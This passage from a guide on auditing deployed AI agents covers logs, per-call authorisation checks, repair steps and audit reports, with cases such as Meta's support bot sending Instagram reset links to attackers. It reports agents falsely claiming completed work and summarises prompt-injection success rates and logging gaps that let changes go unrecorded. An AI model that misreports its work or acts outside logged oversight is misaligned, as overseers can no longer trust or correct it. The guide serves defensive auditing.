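*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's plan, its report and the log of the tool calls it executed. The agent writes the plan and the report itself, and a chat transcript contains nothing more reliable than those. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 679 cases (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting what it had done. The percentage is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport in general. In one case, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

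If the shop's team searched a month of chats for "I've refunded your order", the results could include refunds that the payments service had rejected. A search for customer 274's address would miss any lookup whose result the agent didn't repeat in the chat. At Instagram, the transcript would have lacked the address on file, which was the deciding fact.

### Agents that run for a long time

A log of tool calls can show what an agent did but not why. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) examines agents that summarise long conversations, save notes for later and pass tasks to other agents. Information can change at each of these steps. For example, Dana might write that a manager has approved her refund, and the agent might save "refund approved" and act on it a week later. The tool log would show the refund, but not that the claim of approval came from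 Dana.

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each movement of information in a common format, with its source, the time, any approval and the checks applied. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which had a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults, while the full records revealed 118, and neither raised a false alarm. Most of the planted faults arose between tool calls, so the comparison favours the full records.

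The researchers recommend starting with records of tool calls and approvals. Those are probably enough for a support agent that keeps nothing between conversations, but an agent with long-term memory needs the other records too. Time and storage are weak reasons to omit them, because recording an action in the researchers' software typically took 22 millionths of a second and about 700 bytes.

### Writing the decision and its record together

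Developers often add logging after the rest of the code, and the log can then disagree with what happened. Here is an invented example:

```
# Separate: a refusal ends the function before the log line
if order.owner != customer: return refuse()
log("refund issued", customer, order)
payments.refund(order, amount)
```

This log has no refusals, and it records a refund even if the payments service then fails. If another developer adds a second way to issue refunds and forgets the log line, those refunds will be missing too.

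Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao avoid part of this problem in AgentCap, their authorisation system, by creating the decision and its record in the same branch of the code, from the same values. The shop could do the same:

```
# Together: each decision creates its own record
if order.owner != customer:
    return refuse(record("refused", customer, order, "not the buyer"))
permit = record("allowed", customer, order, "buyer")
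payments.refund(order, amount, permit)
```

When AgentCap allows a call, it puts the record's number into a signed token that expires quickly. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs, so an action can't pass through the gateway without a prior decision. When AgentCap refuses a call, it records the agent, the permission requested and the exact reason.

AgentCap's decision records identify the agent but not the customer, and they show that the agent had permission but not whether the action succeeded. The shop would need to add both missing details. If the payments service stores the permit number with each refund, the team can match refunds to permits. Any refund without a permit bypassed the check, while a permit without a refund suggests that the action failed.

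The team must also be able to trust that nobody has edited the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection from weakest to strongest: none, logs that only accept additions, records linked by hashes, and signed records. A hash is a short value computed from a record's contents. If each record includes the previous one's hash, changing an old record means that its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But hashes can't be used to detect events that the software never recorded.

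### Testing the log itself

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why a team shouldn't rely on a vendor's list of logged events. In August 2025 the researchers changed an agent's settings and looked for the log entries that Microsoft's documentation described. Four kinds of change left no entry, including removing the agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. Someone with permission to edit the agent could therefore have opened it to strangers and extracted its data without leaving a record of either step.

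Microsoft repaired the logging, and Datadog confirmed in October that all four events appeared. By November, two of them were again being logged unreliably. Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a similar fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which sometimes read files without creating an audit log entry until Microsoft fixed the fault.

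The shop can test its log by carrying out one known action of each kind on every channel, waiting a day for slow entries, and checking that each action was recorded. The test should cover refusals and changes to the agent's settings, and the shop should repeat it regularly.

### Instagram as a log query

To find every use of Instagram's gap, an investigator would compare each reset link's destination with the addresses that were on the account beforehand:

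```
for each link in reset_links sent since the tool's launch:
    known = addresses on link.account before link.conversation began
    if link.sent_to not in known: report link
```

The query uses the address on file before the conversation because an intruder who has taken over an account may have replaced the owner's address, and would then pass a check against today's address. An attacker might also have added an address in one conversation and asked for the link in another, so the investigator runs the query again, leaving out any address added through the assistant.

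The search starts at the tool's launch because attackers may have used the flaw before 17 April, the date Meta gave for the start of the breach.

For each link, the query needs the account, destination, time and conversation number. It also needs a dated history of the account's addresses that shows how each was added. Many systems overwrite old addresses, so the investigator may have to recover them from backups or from records of earlier emails to the customer. To protect privacy, the log can store addresses as keyed hashes, which Shah and Kathrotia suggest for fixed identifiers. Two hashes of the same address match, but nobody can feasibly recover the address without the key.

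Every link the query finds means the check failed, but some links went to real owners who had lost access to their old mailbox. To tell owners from intruders, the investigator also needs records of password changes, two-factor settings, logins and devices.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person logged in on a device that the account had used for months | Owner | An intruder may live with the owner or have stolen the device |
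| The same new address received links for many accounts | Intruder | One person may manage several accounts |
| The owner complained from the old mailbox | Intruder | Someone else may control that mailbox |
| The login came from near the owner's home town | Very little | According to Krebs, the attackers' video showed them disguising their location this way |
| The person passed a video check | Little by itself | Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) relays reports that attackers used deepfakes |

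Suppose the query finds 1,000 links, of which 600 led to a password change and a login. The evidence points to the owner in 150 of those cases and to an intruder in 250, and leaves 200 unresolved. The company should report that the check failed 1,000 times and that intruders probably took over between 250 and 450 accounts, rather than giving only an upper bound as Meta did. An owner with a new phone and a new mailbox may look exactly like an intruder, so some cases will stay unresolved until the company contacts the person another way.

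For a gap that reveals data, the query compares the requester with the owner of every record the tool returned. It works only if the company logged what the tool returned.

### The order of repair

The team should stop the damage before it improves the code:

1. Switch off the action at the function that carries it out. Hiding a button may leave the function reachable. On the same day, save a copy of the logs, because routine deletion may remove the oldest entries.
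2. Cancel unused links, codes, tokens and pending approvals. Meta invalidated all existing reset links from the faulty path on the day it discovered the attack. This doesn't remove an intruder who has already logged in, so the team must also end open sessions and restore the owner's contact details. Meta required a fresh identity check on every potentially affected account.
3. Add the missing check where every path must pass. For password resets, that is the function that sends the link, because web chat, the phone line and any forgotten tool all have to use it. Meta's planned check at the "recovery entry point" will protect every reset only if there is no other way in.
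4. Retest the failed case. It should still succeed on a copy of the old version, or the test itself may be broken. On the repaired version, try it on every channel, as a direct tool call, in two steps, and with the address missing. Then confirm that a real owner can still get a link.
5. Look for the same mistake elsewhere, as Meta is doing, starting with other functions that send links and other tools by the same developers.

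The company should notify affected customers at an address it had on file before the incident, because the newest address may belong to the intruder. The team should add the new tests to the set it runs before every release, because a repair can stop working, as the Copilot Studio log did.

The right check isn't the only possible repair, and some of the alternatives are quicker:

| Repair | Effect on Dana's request for order 5302 | Main weakness |
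|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to refund only a customer's own orders | A refund becomes less likely | Another wording or another model may get round it |
| Give the agent a narrower credential | The payments service refuses, if the credential covers only customer 118 | One account that serves everybody can't be this narrow |
| Check every call | The check refuses | It protects only the paths and arguments it covers |
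| Remove the refund tool | The agent can't issue the refund with it | Staff have to handle refunds, and people can fool staff too |

A new instruction to the agent takes minutes to write and may be worth adding as a temporary measure, but the team shouldn't record the gap as closed. If the payments service supports it, an excellent repair is to have the runtime request a credential for a single customer at the start of each conversation. Most shops will need a check on every call, whether or not they also use the narrower credential.

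On 949 prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set, AgentCap's per-call checks cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, and against GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o worked because the policy didn't restrict the argument that the attacker changed. A shop would have the same problem if its rule covered the order number but not the account receiving the refund. AgentCap also reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks the models completed when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

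### When to audit again

An audit result applies to the system that the team tested. Five kinds of change should trigger a new audit of the affected parts:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or new software around it | All conversation tests, and direct calls for the highest-weight cells |
| New tool | Matrix rows, code tracing, direct calls and conversations |
| New channel | Identity checks and every cell for that channel |
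| New vendor | Permissions, the log test, and every path through the vendor's software |
| New recovery flow | Every highest-weight cell, including reset links to an unrelated mailbox |

Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which the ranking of models reversed when researchers ran them in different runtimes. An update to the framework around the model, which is easy to overlook, could therefore also change how often an agent refuses.

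The team also has to find out about changes. A contract can require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model or altering a login setting. For its own agents, the team can save the settings at each audit and compare them with the live ones every week, which reveals changes even if they are missing from the vendor's log.

### Which laws and certificates cover deployed agents

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would not require the shop to audit its agent, because they apply to model developers and the shop only pays to use somebody else's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, from 2028 at the earliest, according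 to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

These laws would be a poor fit even for a company that trains its own models, because they focus on catastrophic risks. One example in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, a much more serious harm than the theft of an Instagram account.

California's cybersecurity audit rule, part of its privacy law, applies to ordinary businesses that meet certain criteria. From April 2030, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California’s New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026), a business must complete an audit whenever it met the criteria in the preceding year. Wilson Elser's *California’s CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* lists authentication and least-privilege access among the parts an auditor must assess where they apply.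 An auditor could assess both without checking whether Dana can refund order 5302, so the shop should name the agent and its access matrix in the audit's scope.

AIUC-1 is a voluntary certification for deployed agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as a combination of adversarial testing and an audit of a company's controls. The process typically takes four to eight weeks and often starts with the company's riskiest agents, according to the audit firm Schellman.

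A certificate is useful evidence, but AIUC-1's wording can be read narrowly. As LatticeFlow AI presents it, one control limits agents to actions "consistent with operational context and declared objectives". Instagram's tool could arguably have met that control, because its purpose was to send reset links. Another control requires a company to enforce user access privileges "to AI systems", which an auditor could take to cover who may use the agent but not whose records it may open for them. Customers should ask whether the tests included one customer requesting another's data.

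### Accepting an audit report

California's rule offers a good minimum for any audit report. According to Ropes & Gray's *California’s CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026), the report must identify the policies and practices assessed, the criteria used and the specific evidence examined. For an AI agent, the company should accept the report only if:

- it names the agent, model version, tools, channels and test dates;
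- it gives rule, check and test coverage as shares of all the cells in the matrix;
- every highest-weight cell has a rule, a traced check and a direct test;
- each forbidden request has a control, and records show the effect of both;
- the team found its own test actions in the log under the right requester;
- every gap has a look-back result, even if the result is that nobody can tell;
- every gap has a repair that passed its retest, or the action remains switched off;
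- it lists everything the team couldn't test, with the reason.

A high overall score shouldn't make up for failing one of these conditions. If the team hasn't tested password resets by email, for example, the company can keep them disabled and accept the rest of the report.

An outside auditor or a business customer should ask to see the evidence behind the results and choose which cells to examine. Suppose the evidence for ten of the shop's 96 cells is faulty. A random sample of ten cells would have about a 31% chance of including none of the faulty ones, so the auditor should examine all 24 highest-weight cells and sample the others.

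For each chosen cell, the auditor asks for the written rule, the line of code that enforces it and the log record of a refused call. The auditor can then watch the team send the forbidden call again. The auditor can also ask the team to trace one real refund from the payments database back to the customer who requested it. A vendor may have good reasons not to show other customers' data or its full source code, but it can demonstrate a refusal with two test accounts. If the vendor won't do this, the customer should treat the cell as untested.
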